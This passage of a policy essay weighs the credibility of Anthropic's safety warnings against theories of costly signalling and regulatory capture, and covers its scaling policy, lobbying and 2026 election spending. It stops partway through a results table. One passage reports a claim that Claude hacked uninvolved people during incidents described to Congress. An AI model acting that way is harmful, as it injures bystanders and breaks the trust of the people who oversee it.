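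A company that warns about its product but asks lawmakers for nothing also looks odd. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund make this point about Anthropic's safety policy in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI. They note that the company blames a collective action problem, in which no developer can safely slow down alone, and say that by its own logic it should push harder for regulation. Similarly, if a chemical company announced that its industry might poison a city and then took no interest in the law on chemical plants, few people would think it meant what it said.

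Amodei has argued that Anthropic's sacrifices should settle whether it is sincere. In October 2026 he replied to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had listed nine reasons to doubt the company. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows AI closely, reproduced the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The sacrifices Amodei listed included strict biological safeguards, a delay in releasing Mythos, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, support for controls on chip exports, the clash with the Pentagon, and a recent contribution of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. He also said that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed.

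Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, accepts that the company lost a good deal by making these decisions. He adds that in several cases other considerations forced the decision, in ways the public could not always see.

Under Potters and van Winden's model, the best evidence on the list is whatever a purely commercial company would not have done. Turning away Chinese customers and delaying a finished product both lose revenue with no obvious return. Biological safeguards are more ambiguous, because a company might also want them for fear of lawsuits. Amodei's claim about SB 53 is weaker still, because he made it a year later and most legislators cannot check what the company asked for in private.

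Even a perfect signal of this kind would show only that Anthropic's leaders believe what they say, and they could still be wrong. To judge whether they are right, a legislator needs their record of predictions, and the 2023 warning about biological weapons is one of the few that included a date.

The warning's deadline fell in 2025 or 2026, and the record is mixed. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, according to Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of its safety policy. By October 2026 Amodei cited worrying results from trials of how much models help people with biology, and possible attempts at misuse that the company had blocked. The warning looks better supported than it did in February, but it was a claim about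 what AI could enable, and such claims are hard to prove right or wrong.

### Which messengers people believe

A 1966 experiment by the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams fits the theory well. Students read an interview in which either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor argued for giving the courts more power or less. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones, because readers gave him credit for arguing against his own interest.

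The students could easily tell what the criminal stood to gain. An AI company's interest in regulation is much harder to judge, because the same rule might burden it, shield it from competitors or reassure its customers. An endorsement should therefore persuade more people when it comes from a company they expect to oppose the bill than from one known for wanting rules, and each further endorsement from Anthropic surprises people less.

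An individual can often send a clearer signal than a company. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that he had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI and thought both cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. *AISN #81*, a newsletter of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, describes a surge of public attention to AI risk in the days that followed (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

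Anthropic had been warning about the same dangers for years, but Coxon gave up a job to do so and had no product to sell. Several chief executives also called for a slowdown in the same days, which added to the attention, so nobody can say how much of the surge was due to him. The attention also doesn't show that people believed him, since some will have read his post without being convinced.

His resignation from Anthropic also supported the company's claim that the danger is real, since someone with inside knowledge acted on it, but undermined its claim to be the company to handle that danger.

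### Distrust from people who share the worry

Some of Anthropic's harshest critics think it understates the problem. They mainly accuse it of breaking promises, most importantly those in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023 and the first framework of its kind from an AI company. The policy set out which safeguards had to be in place before models reached each new level of capability. Anthropic called it a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophe without adequate protection, which implied that it would pause if the protection was not ready.

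The first version included an exception for loosening the rules in an extreme emergency, and the second extended it to cases in which a competitor was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Many readers missed the exception or thought it unimportant.

On February 24, 2026, version 3.0 removed the implied promise to pause. It also turned some of the most demanding measures, such as protecting a model against theft by a hostile state, into recommendations for the whole industry. It kept the safeguards already in force. Anthropic added a Risk Report every three to six months and a nonbinding roadmap of safety goals.

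Karnofsky (2026), writing in a personal capacity, defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He accepts that the old policy gave the impression of a firm commitment to pause and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. But he says a voluntary pause was never one of the policy's main goals, and he thinks rigid commitments push companies towards measures that turn out not to help. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of his post disputed his account of the policy's goals. One quoted an early description of such policies, which said developers would delay "if needed", and thought it strange to read an unstated exception for competitors into those words.

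Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a "credible signal" that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have spurred others to act. They think a report that finds the risk unacceptably high and then justifies releasing the model anyway would not have the same effect. Karnofsky replies that for a long time a company may be unable to show either that its models are safe or that they are dangerous. If it stopped work alone during that period, he expects people would mostly see it as crying wolf.

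Both views may be right about different lawmakers. A pause would cost the company billions, which would prove its sincerity but not supply the missing evidence for its warnings. It would probably do a lot to persuade a legislator who already half believed the company, and very little to persuade one who already thought its staff were sincere but alarmist.

Warnings that hurt the company have another drawback, which Anthropic gave as a reason for the change. When crossing a threshold would trigger a pause, the company has an incentive not to declare that it has crossed it. Suppose a warning would hurt the company so much that it warns about only 40% of serious risks and 5% of harmless ones. A legislator who hears a warning then becomes 77% confident that the risk is serious, nearly as confident as after the scientist's warning. But the company stays silent about 60% of the serious risks, so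 a legislator who hears nothing learns little, and their confidence falls only to 21%.

Williams and Freund disliked the new version of the policy at first but became more positive, because they think it "better to be honest about constraints" than to keep promises that Anthropic would not follow. That is a reasonable judgement of the policy, but people who relied on the old promise now have grounds to discount the new ones. Williams and Freund say that rebuilding trust will depend on whether the company follows through.

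Other developers have lost credibility in similar ways. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (July 2026) described a wider pattern. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all gradually abandoned bans on military uses since 2024. A legislator who hears a new voluntary promise from any of these companies has good reason to ask whether it kept its earlier ones.

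The distrust became a public campaign on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, which had also organised the 2023 statement on extinction that Amodei signed, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accused the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, of using its safety reputation to court investors, employees and the public, and of quietly weakening its pledges.

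*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center added in its announcement that Anthropic was presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage and had lobbied to weaken safety bills. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by November 24. The share sale still raised a record sum of more than $81 billion.

The signatories disagree about AI. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that advanced AI could well kill everyone. Guillaume Verdon founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Both could sign because they only had to agree that Anthropic's conduct does not match its warnings, not on whether the warnings are true. The coalition is impressively broad, but its members chose to sign, so the number of signatures does not measure how many legislators or voters share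 their view.

Amodei had answered much of this the month before, in his reply to Calvin. He described a "race to the top", in which a company raises the standard for everyone by showing that responsible development is possible, and he said this works far better from the frontier. On this view, warning about the technology is consistent with spending heavily on it. Calvin's list included deals for $500 billion of computing power, which Amodei treats as ordinary business. He defended the changes to the scaling policy as necessary flexibility.

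Amodei conceded more on another item. Calvin said that Anthropic had written to Congress about incidents in which Claude hacked uninvolved people, blaming a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and had later walked the letter back. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled this better. For a legislator, this may be the most damaging of the nine items, because the company was describing specific events to Congress, knew more about them than anyone reading the letter, and erred in its own favour.

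## Regulatory capture and how to test for it

Anthropic's opponents in Washington call its warnings unreliable and also accuse it of spreading fear of AI to get laws that its smaller competitors cannot afford to obey. This would be regulatory capture, in which an industry turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. A sincere company and a cynical one might ask Congress for the same law, so the accusation is easy to make and hard to disprove. But economists have worked out who should gain and who should pay if it is true, and outsiders can check those predictions.

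### Why an industry would want rules

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit, whereas many economists had assumed that it protects the public from the industry. Only the state can lawfully force people to hand over money or stop doing something, and an industry can profit from that power by asking for subsidies, limits on new competitors, restraints on rival products, or fixed prices.

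Limits on new competitors are often worth more to established firms than a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms. Stigler used this to explain why American oil refiners had got quotas on imported oil instead of cash subsidies. He also noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed US airlines, had not let any new major carrier start since 1938. Railroads used state weight limits against trucks. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

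Stigler's evidence did not fully support his conclusion. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that he tested only truck weight limits and occupational licensing, and that a government acting for the public might have produced the same patterns. For example, states with long railroad hauls allowed heavier trucks, but heavy trucks may also have endangered fewer people in those states. Within a decade of Stigler's paper, Congress had deregulated airlines and trucking, which is hard to explain if those industries controlled their regulators. Stigler also assumed that what helps an industry hurts the public, but a rule can sometimes help both.

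Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explained why such rules can be popular. Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, used the example of American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained customers whenever the legal shops were shut, according to a book review from the Independent Institute. The Baptists gave politicians a reason for the laws that they could state in public. Yandle adds that a carefully written rule can limit competition while the public thinks it is the only beneficiary (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2025).

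The R Street Institute, a think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists in Yandle's theory and established AI companies as the bootleggers. A safety-focused developer might be both at once. But we can't use the theory to judge whether the Baptists are right. Bootleggers' support for a law is a reason to read its clauses carefully, but it isn't evidence that drinking is harmless. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called his own theory crude.

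### What a fixed cost does to small firms

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explained that a company can gain from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its competitors' costs by more. Suppose a large firm and several small ones sell the same service for $10. A new rule adds 50 cents to the large firm's cost per sale and $1.50 to each small firm's. If the small firms raise their price to $11.50 to cover the increase, the large firm can charge the same and keep an extra dollar on each sale.

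Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, note that this strategy is more believable than selling at a loss to ruin competitors, because the large firm gains at once without having to drive anyone out of the market. Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984) applied the idea to regulation in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* and showed that under certain conditions even the disadvantaged firms can gain, presumably because they can charge more too.

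AI safety laws mostly add fixed costs, which do not depend on how many customers a company has. Serving one more customer costs no more than before, so prices need not rise. Suppose that complying with a law costs every company $30 million a year. A large firm gains only if that cost drives competitors out or stops new ones from starting.

| Annual revenue | Share of revenue if the law covers everyone | Share if firms under $500 million are exempt |
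|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 15% | 0% |
| $600 million | 5% | 5% |
| $50 billion | 0.06% | 0.06% |

If the law covers everyone, the smallest firm pays 250 times as large a share of its revenue as the largest firm. The threshold removes that burden but leaves the middle firm paying 83 times the largest firm's share. It also creates a cliff, because a firm with $499 million in revenue pays nothing and a firm with $501 million pays about 6% of its revenue. If the firm keeps 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar of revenue, it has to reach $650 million before it is better off than just below the threshold. Legislators can soften the cliff by phasing the duties in.

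The $30 million figure is invented and probably high for a law that mainly requires disclosure. At $3 million, every share in the table would be a tenth as large. Revenue is also a poor measure of what a firm can afford if it relies on investors' money. For Safe Superintelligence, $30 million would be about 0.4% of the $7 billion it has raised.

Even useful rules can favor large, established firms over small ones. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) describes two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Established drug companies can afford US regulators' required tests far more easily than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010, which aimed to make banks safer, led many smaller banks to leave the business.

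SB 1047 based its threshold on a model's training cost and computing power, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act set theirs at $500 million in company revenue.

Policy researcher Dean Ball, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), prefers regulatory thresholds based on companies rather than models. A frontier model becomes ordinary within a year or two, so a fixed model threshold will eventually cover small firms that may be unable to comply. A revenue threshold will also cover more firms as the industry grows, but only after they have found customers.

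Politicians tend to favour small firms. When the US government shared out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they used each day, and the largest 3.8%. Stigler took this as typical of what happens when an industry with many firms seeks help from government. An exemption for start-ups is therefore weak evidence that the large companies behind a law are generous, since legislators might have insisted on one anyway.

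### What counts as proof

A company can also capture officials by overloading them with information. Wendy Wagner, who led the study of toxic-substance rules described earlier, called this information capture in a 2010 article in the *Duke Law Journal*. An agency has to consider every comment it receives, so firms have little reason to be brief. Public-interest groups lack the resources to keep up with the technical detail and drop out, which leaves officials dealing only with the industry. Tran and colleagues found little sign of this in public comments on US AI policy.

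Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited the 2014 book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, thought that scholars and journalists alleged capture too easily. They wanted an accuser to give a defensible account of what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused it.

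By that standard, neither heavy lobbying nor a bad law that the industry had no part in proves capture. Carpenter and Moss also separate strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than having no regulation, from weak capture, in which the industry has skewed the rules in its favor but they still do some good. Only strong capture is a reason to have no regulation, so people who object to weak capture should want a better law.

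Intent is hard to prove because companies seldom write it down. The public interest is especially hard to define for AI because people disagree about how dangerous it is, and many arguments about capture in AI come from that disagreement. For example, if AI could help someone kill thousands of people, a law that makes developers publish their precautions serves the public even if it suits a large company. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary would see the same law as a burden with no benefit.

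### What researchers have found in AI policy

In 17 interviews for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked AI policy experts, including congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, which channels of industry influence mattered most. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

| Channel | Interviews | What it means |
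|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems and remedies officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Shaping research through money, jobs and access to computing |
| Information management | 9 | Holding back awkward facts and publicising good ones |
| Status | 7 | Officials' deference to executives and engineers |
| Media capture | 7 | Influence on press coverage |

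Most of these experts feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, which is the kind of capture Stigler had in mind and most commentators on AI mean. One of the three thought this was not yet a goal for AI developers, because they had not found a way to make money. That reason no longer holds, since Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $65 billion by August 2026, according to Bloomberg. An economist gave a more durable reason, that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". A $30 million compliance bill adds 3% to the cost of a $1 billion training run.

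Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. Their opinions date from early 2024, before any of the state laws passed and before AI companies put large sums into elections. The interviews show what well-placed people worried about, but they cannot show how far any channel of influence changed a rule.

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that safety research can help AI companies avoid binding rules. They borrow a distinction between avoiding a law and changing it, which the law professor Tim Wu made in 2003 when writing about file-sharing software. The software's designers tried to avoid copyright law instead of lobbying to change it. Yew and Judge think AI companies use technology to do both. For example, encryption can put data outside the reach of privacy law, and tests of dangerous capabilities can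 influence what future laws require.

Companies present these tests as rigorous enough for the public to rely on their voluntary promises, but too new for legislators to require. In 2023 OpenAI called the science of AI risk evaluation "nascent" and urged the government to help it mature. The next year Amodei wrote in his response to SB 1047 that the field's newness was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge also quote Anthropic's assurance to customers in 2023 that its scaling policy would not alter current uses of Claude.

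Yew and Judge do not say that the tests are ineffective, and the argument about newness could be both convenient and true. Anthropic's later request for mandatory testing is consistent with either reading.

Other scholars are more sceptical of regulation. According to its abstract, reproduced on the Longterm Wiki, Metcalf's 2025 paper *AI safety and regulatory capture* argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture and that too little has been written about the problem. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the law professor Gregory Dickinson expects companies such as Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to restrain them, because they gain a lot from favourable rules, while the costs are spread thinly over everyone else. He would rely instead on general laws about fraud, injury and contracts, which judges already apply to new technology. These laws work well for ordinary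 harms, but courts can award damages only after harm has occurred, which is little help against a catastrophe.

### The accusation against Anthropic

In October 2025 Jack Clark published a talk in which he called AI "a real and mysterious creature" and asked companies to be open about what they were building. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and presidential adviser, replied on X that "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear ..." (Axios, *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash*). He also held the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups (404 Media, *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*).

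Amodei replied in a statement a week later that Anthropic preferred one federal standard to a patchwork of state laws and had supported SB 53 only after the bill exempted all but the largest developers.

The argument resumed in August 2026, after a guest on the podcast Sacks co-hosts accused Amodei of wanting only Anthropic and the government to decide who may use the most powerful AI. Sacks repeated the charge of capture. He said an AI regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and would keep American models waiting while China's went ahead.

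Amodei answered on X that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but blamed the cost of computing.

Kahn sided mostly with Amodei. San Francisco regulates its restaurants, and big chains probably find it easier to comply, yet the city has more than 3,000 restaurants and safer food. The comparison supports the general point that regulation and competition can coexist. But it cannot show how many AI developers would survive a licensing agency, because a restaurant costs far less to open than a frontier laboratory.

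Sacks also makes an argument that is separate from regulatory capture. He wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize". This objection concerns who should control the technology, so it would still apply even if the rules cost start-ups nothing and Anthropic lost money on them.

### Who pays and who is exempt

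The laws Anthropic has supported apply mainly to companies of its size. SB 53 does not require a start-up with $200 million in revenue to publish a safety framework, but it does require this of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. For companies that large, the cost is too small to affect competition among them. Anthropic first published a framework in 2023, so the law cost it less than it would cost a company without one, but its closest competitors had frameworks too.

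The accusation is stronger when it concerns companies that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Ball notes that these developers often cannot monitor how people use their models, and that users can remove the safeguards, often with little computing power. If a law required every frontier developer to prevent misuse after release, a closed company like Anthropic could comply, but an open-weight developer could not, whatever its revenue. Such a law would raise rivals' costs much more than paperwork does. Amodei says he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks. How a proposal treats misuse after release is a better test of that claim than its revenue threshold.

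Sacks's claim about responsibility is weaker. The sponsors of the California and New York bills wanted a law with or without Anthropic's support. Even if Anthropic had the motive Sacks describes, it did not do enough to be the main cause of state regulation.

### Which rules the company wants

A company that only wants to burden others should avoid rules that bind itself. Anthropic has supported several rules that bind it, but some cost it little. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want to turn its existing practices into law, so that it avoids new spending while competitors have to catch up. SB 53 fits that description fairly well, since Anthropic already did much of what the law requires.

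The proposals of 2026 are better evidence, because they would let federal officials block a model that Anthropic wanted to sell. Anthropic was also fighting the government that would receive this power. In June the Trump administration had temporarily restricted foreign access to one of the company's models, Fable 5, but in October Anthropic was still circulating a bill to grant the power. A company planning to capture a regulator would more likely wait for a friendlier one. But the power would also apply to Anthropic's competitors, and the company may expect to pass tests that others fail.

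Its record on stricter rules is worse. It sought weaker enforcement in SB 1047 and criticised New York's bill. Its own draft federal bill sets a high bar for blocking a model and would override some state laws. But it opposed the moratorium on state AI laws that much of the industry would have welcomed.

Taken together, the evidence favors Anthropic's critics in the safety movement, who say it wants lighter rules than its warnings imply. The company does not appear to be seeking heavy rules to shut out start-ups. Carpenter calls the influence these critics describe corrosive capture, in which an industry weakens regulation instead of using it to keep competitors out. The case is not proven, because someone can sincerely think a stricter bill is badly designed, and independent experts often shared Anthropic's reasons for opposing particular clauses.

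### Capture by companies that oppose rules

Sacks used the term only for companies that ask for regulation, but an industry can also capture policy by preventing regulation. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 methods of capture and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The arguments that most often accompanied these instances were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires leaving companies alone. The AI Accountability Lab, where several of the researchers work, says the articles covered the negotiations on the European Union's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France.

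Birhane and colleagues say that their count of 249 does not measure how much capture occurs. An article that reports a company's lobbying does not show that a rule changed, so by Carpenter and Moss's standard, most of the 249 are only attempts at influence.

The fight over SB 1047 shows the pattern in the United States. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* notes that large parts of the industry fought a bill that would have imposed basic documentation and review on a very narrow class of models. The national interest now gives opponents of regulation a moral argument, as sobriety did for the bootleggers. *Bootleggers & Baptists*, a 2018 working paper by another former government economist, found that which moral argument wins can vary dramatically from one administration to the next, and the argument about beating China has suited the current administration.

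Several experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues had seen companies try to win an exemption or pass their duties to somebody else. Cédric O, a former French minister, helped found the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted it. Others pushed for rules on the businesses that use general-purpose models instead of on the companies that build them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which a weak safety standard placed only on the businesses that adapt an AI model can make the final product less safe than no standard at all. In the same model, suitable standards on both the builder and the adapter improve both safety and performance.

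The accusers have interests as well. 404 Media accepted that talk of danger can make AI companies look valuable and help established firms, but said the charge would carry more weight from someone other than Sacks and Elon Musk, who had influenced AI policy by working for the president. The accusers' motives don't show whether they are right, and the same is true of Anthropic's.

### Capture without a plan

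Carpenter and Moss's definition requires intent, but officials can come to see a problem as the industry does without anyone planning it. The legal scholar James Kwak argued that this happened to financial regulators before the 2008 crisis. They admired bankers, knew them socially and identified with them, so they found the bankers' arguments convincing. None of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed saw officials identifying with the AI industry in this way, but several described politicians who wanted to be near "the cool tech CEO" and executives who treated anyone outside the industry as out of date.

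Safety-focused developers could contribute to regulatory capture while being sincere. Some people interviewed by Wei and colleagues worried that Anthropic's scaling policy and companies' voluntary 2023 White House commitments were setting the agenda for regulation. SB 53 requires roughly the safety framework that Anthropic had invented for itself. Legislators may have copied the idea because it was good, or because it was the only developed one they had been shown. An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues that focusing on a few uses of AI, such as producing text and images, lets police and military uses go unexamined.

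This kind of capture can happen without anyone profiting from it, so asking who pays and who is exempt will not reveal it. A better test is to ask where officials got their idea of the problem, and whether people with no tie to the industry would have described it differently. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical experts in government and more research funding from sources other than companies.

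Even the effect of those experts is open to interpretation. The former congressional staffer said that offices with more technical expertise are sometimes less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. This may be because the experts brought the industry's outlook with them, or because they recognised some bad ideas.

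## Publicity, public opinion and election spending

Officials are most likely to adopt an industry's view of a problem when few other people are talking to them about it. Publicity draws in voters, reporters, governors, rival companies and candidates looking for an issue. A safety-focused developer that argues its case in public therefore influences who will decide it, usually without knowing who they will be.

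### Who joins the fight

Schattschneider opened *The Semisovereign People* (1960) with the 1943 Harlem riot, which began with a fight between a soldier and a policeman in a hotel lobby. Neither man controlled what followed, and Schattschneider thought politics often worked the same way. A few people start a dispute, a much larger audience watches, and whichever part of the audience joins in usually settles it. The winning side therefore wants to keep the dispute private, while the losing side brings in outsiders. Those outsiders have grievances of their own and may change what the fight is about.

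Political scientists call the amount of attention the public pays to an issue its salience. Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) uses salience to explain why business so often gets the rules it wants and sometimes fails badly. Understanding Society's *Quiet politics* (2011) describes the book as a careful comparison of corporate governance in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. The book focuses on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against the wishes of the target company's managers. Thousands of people can lose their jobs in a takeover, but the rules that permit or prevent takeovers concern voting rights and classes of shares, and hardly any voters follow them.

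The four countries ended up with different takeover rules, which followed what organised managers wanted much more closely than which party was in power. In the late 1990s the managers of France's largest companies gave up the friendly cross-shareholdings that had protected them, and hostile bids became a real risk. German managers wanted to keep their protection and largely did. Dutch managers held off investors who wanted to strip companies of their legal defences. In Japan an internet company's hostile bid for a broadcaster caused a sensation in 2005. Experts convened by the economics ministry then drew up guidelines that allowed for defences.

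Culpepper attributes the managers' influence to their lobbying capacity and the deference of legislators, not to campaign donations. He contrasts takeovers with executive pay, which is no less technical but angers voters. Managers could not count on the same deference on pay because politicians could gain by opposing them. His evidence covers one policy area in four rich countries, and an issue may also stay quiet because nobody powerful is unhappy with it. Still, the mechanism is plausible for AI, since legislators can safely defer to experts when voters aren't paying attention.

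Mark Smith reached a related conclusion about the United States in *American Business and Political Power* (2000). He found that businesses did not win more often when they were united. To identify issues on which they agreed, he used more than 2,000 from 1953 to 1996 on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position, since the Chamber avoids subjects that divide its members. The issues that unite business, such as taxes and union law, also tend to be prominent and partisan, so legislators look to public opinion and the last election. United business won when the public was already sympathetic.

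A company that wants to avoid rules should keep the subject technical and hire good lobbyists. The moratorium on state AI laws failed once its opponents had made it a public fight.

A company that wants rules its industry opposes is worse off if everyone stays quiet, because its opponents have more lobbyists and need only preserve the status quo. It may need publicity, as Netscape did. The American public also seems receptive. *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites September polls in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 60% thought AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers. Most voters seem to take such warnings seriously, though lawmakers may discount them when they come from a company with a stake in the outcome.

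Such polls record what people say about AI when asked. They do not show that people think about AI when they vote, which a company that relies on the public's help also needs them to do. Publicity also exposes the company to reprisals from a government that dislikes the company's message.

### Lobbying in 2025 and 2026

AI companies still do much of their political work through lobbyists. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, found that more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists now lobby on AI. Fortune (2026) reported that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026. Alphabet and Meta accounted for 174 of them.

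Both Anthropic and OpenAI have raised their spending steeply since early 2025.

| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | $360,000 | $560,000 |
| April to June 2025 | Under $1 million | Just over $600,000 |
| July to December 2025 | More than $1.7 million in all | Under $1 million a quarter |
| January to March 2026 | $1.6 million | $1 million |
| April to June 2026 | $1.97 million | $1.2 million |

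The 2025 ranges follow from the growth rates and totals that The Next Web and Axios reported. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than the $3.1 million it spent in all of 2025. In the second quarter, its lobbyists met lawmakers from both chambers and officials from the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury.

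POGO counted about $7.5 million in third-quarter spending by Anthropic, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia together, 22% more than in the second quarter and nearly 60% more than a year before. Its figures imply that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, while the figures from The Next Web in the table add up to $4.42 million, but both sources show spending rising. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology firm (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

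By October 2026, not all of the money in elections was being spent against AI regulation. An advocate quoted by POGO complained that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", which was a fair description of lobbying in Washington a few years earlier.

### Two networks of election money

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in backing. Its donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. The group wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes its purpose as blocking state rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. OpenAI itself did not fund the group, but the company's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, helped found it.

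This model of election spending came from the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC, Fairshake, spent heavily in 2024 against candidates who favoured strict rules. Such a fund can influence legislators without spending in their districts if they believe it might spend there.

Public First appeared a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Amodei gave it $1 million of his own money, and Anthropic made two gifts of $20 million to Public First Action, the second in late July 2026. Earle calls Public First Action a super PAC, but Sledge (2026), in the Intercept article *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, says that Anthropic's money went to a nonprofit associated with the network, on the condition that the nonprofit not spend it on elections.

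If Sledge is right, the $40 million is better described as advocacy money than campaign money, and it is weaker evidence that Anthropic has taken sides in elections. Even with the restriction, though, a gift that pays for an organisation's policy work and staff can free other donors' money for campaigns. Earle reports that Public First Action gave $3 million to a committee backing one congressional candidate, which the restriction would allow only if the money came from other donors.

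Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million given by AI companies, executives and investors on both sides to super PACs and groups that do not disclose their donors. The Center, which wants tighter limits on political money, objects that a tiny group of people with a stake in the outcome is choosing who will regulate them. That objection applies to Anthropic as much as to its opponents, even if Anthropic has good reasons for spending.

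### The Bores primary

The two networks opposed each other in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had co-written the RAISE Act. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, though Sledge's total of $21.3 million for both networks implies a little over $13 million. By either figure, Public First outspent Leading the Future, but Bores lost to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher.

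Leading the Future achieved its aim of defeating a candidate who had written a state AI law. But Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too, and he later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) calls this "hardly a win" for the group. By the same reasoning, it was not much of a loss for Public First. The two networks spent more than $20 million on a race between candidates who both wanted to regulate AI, so the money did almost nothing to directly gain either network votes in Congress.

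The race mattered more as a signal to other legislators. They could see that he was attacked for writing an AI law, and that the attack brought him a defender with more money, though he still lost. Nobody has measured which impression was stronger. Sledge thinks the race may have led the industry to spend less visibly, because afterwards Leading the Future spent modestly and mostly in safe seats. By late October, contested general elections had received only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending.

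### Claims of success in November

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins on November 3, 2026. AI super PACs had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats during the cycle. They had mixed results in some of the races where they spent the most or where the two sides differed.

| Race | AI money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future, $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
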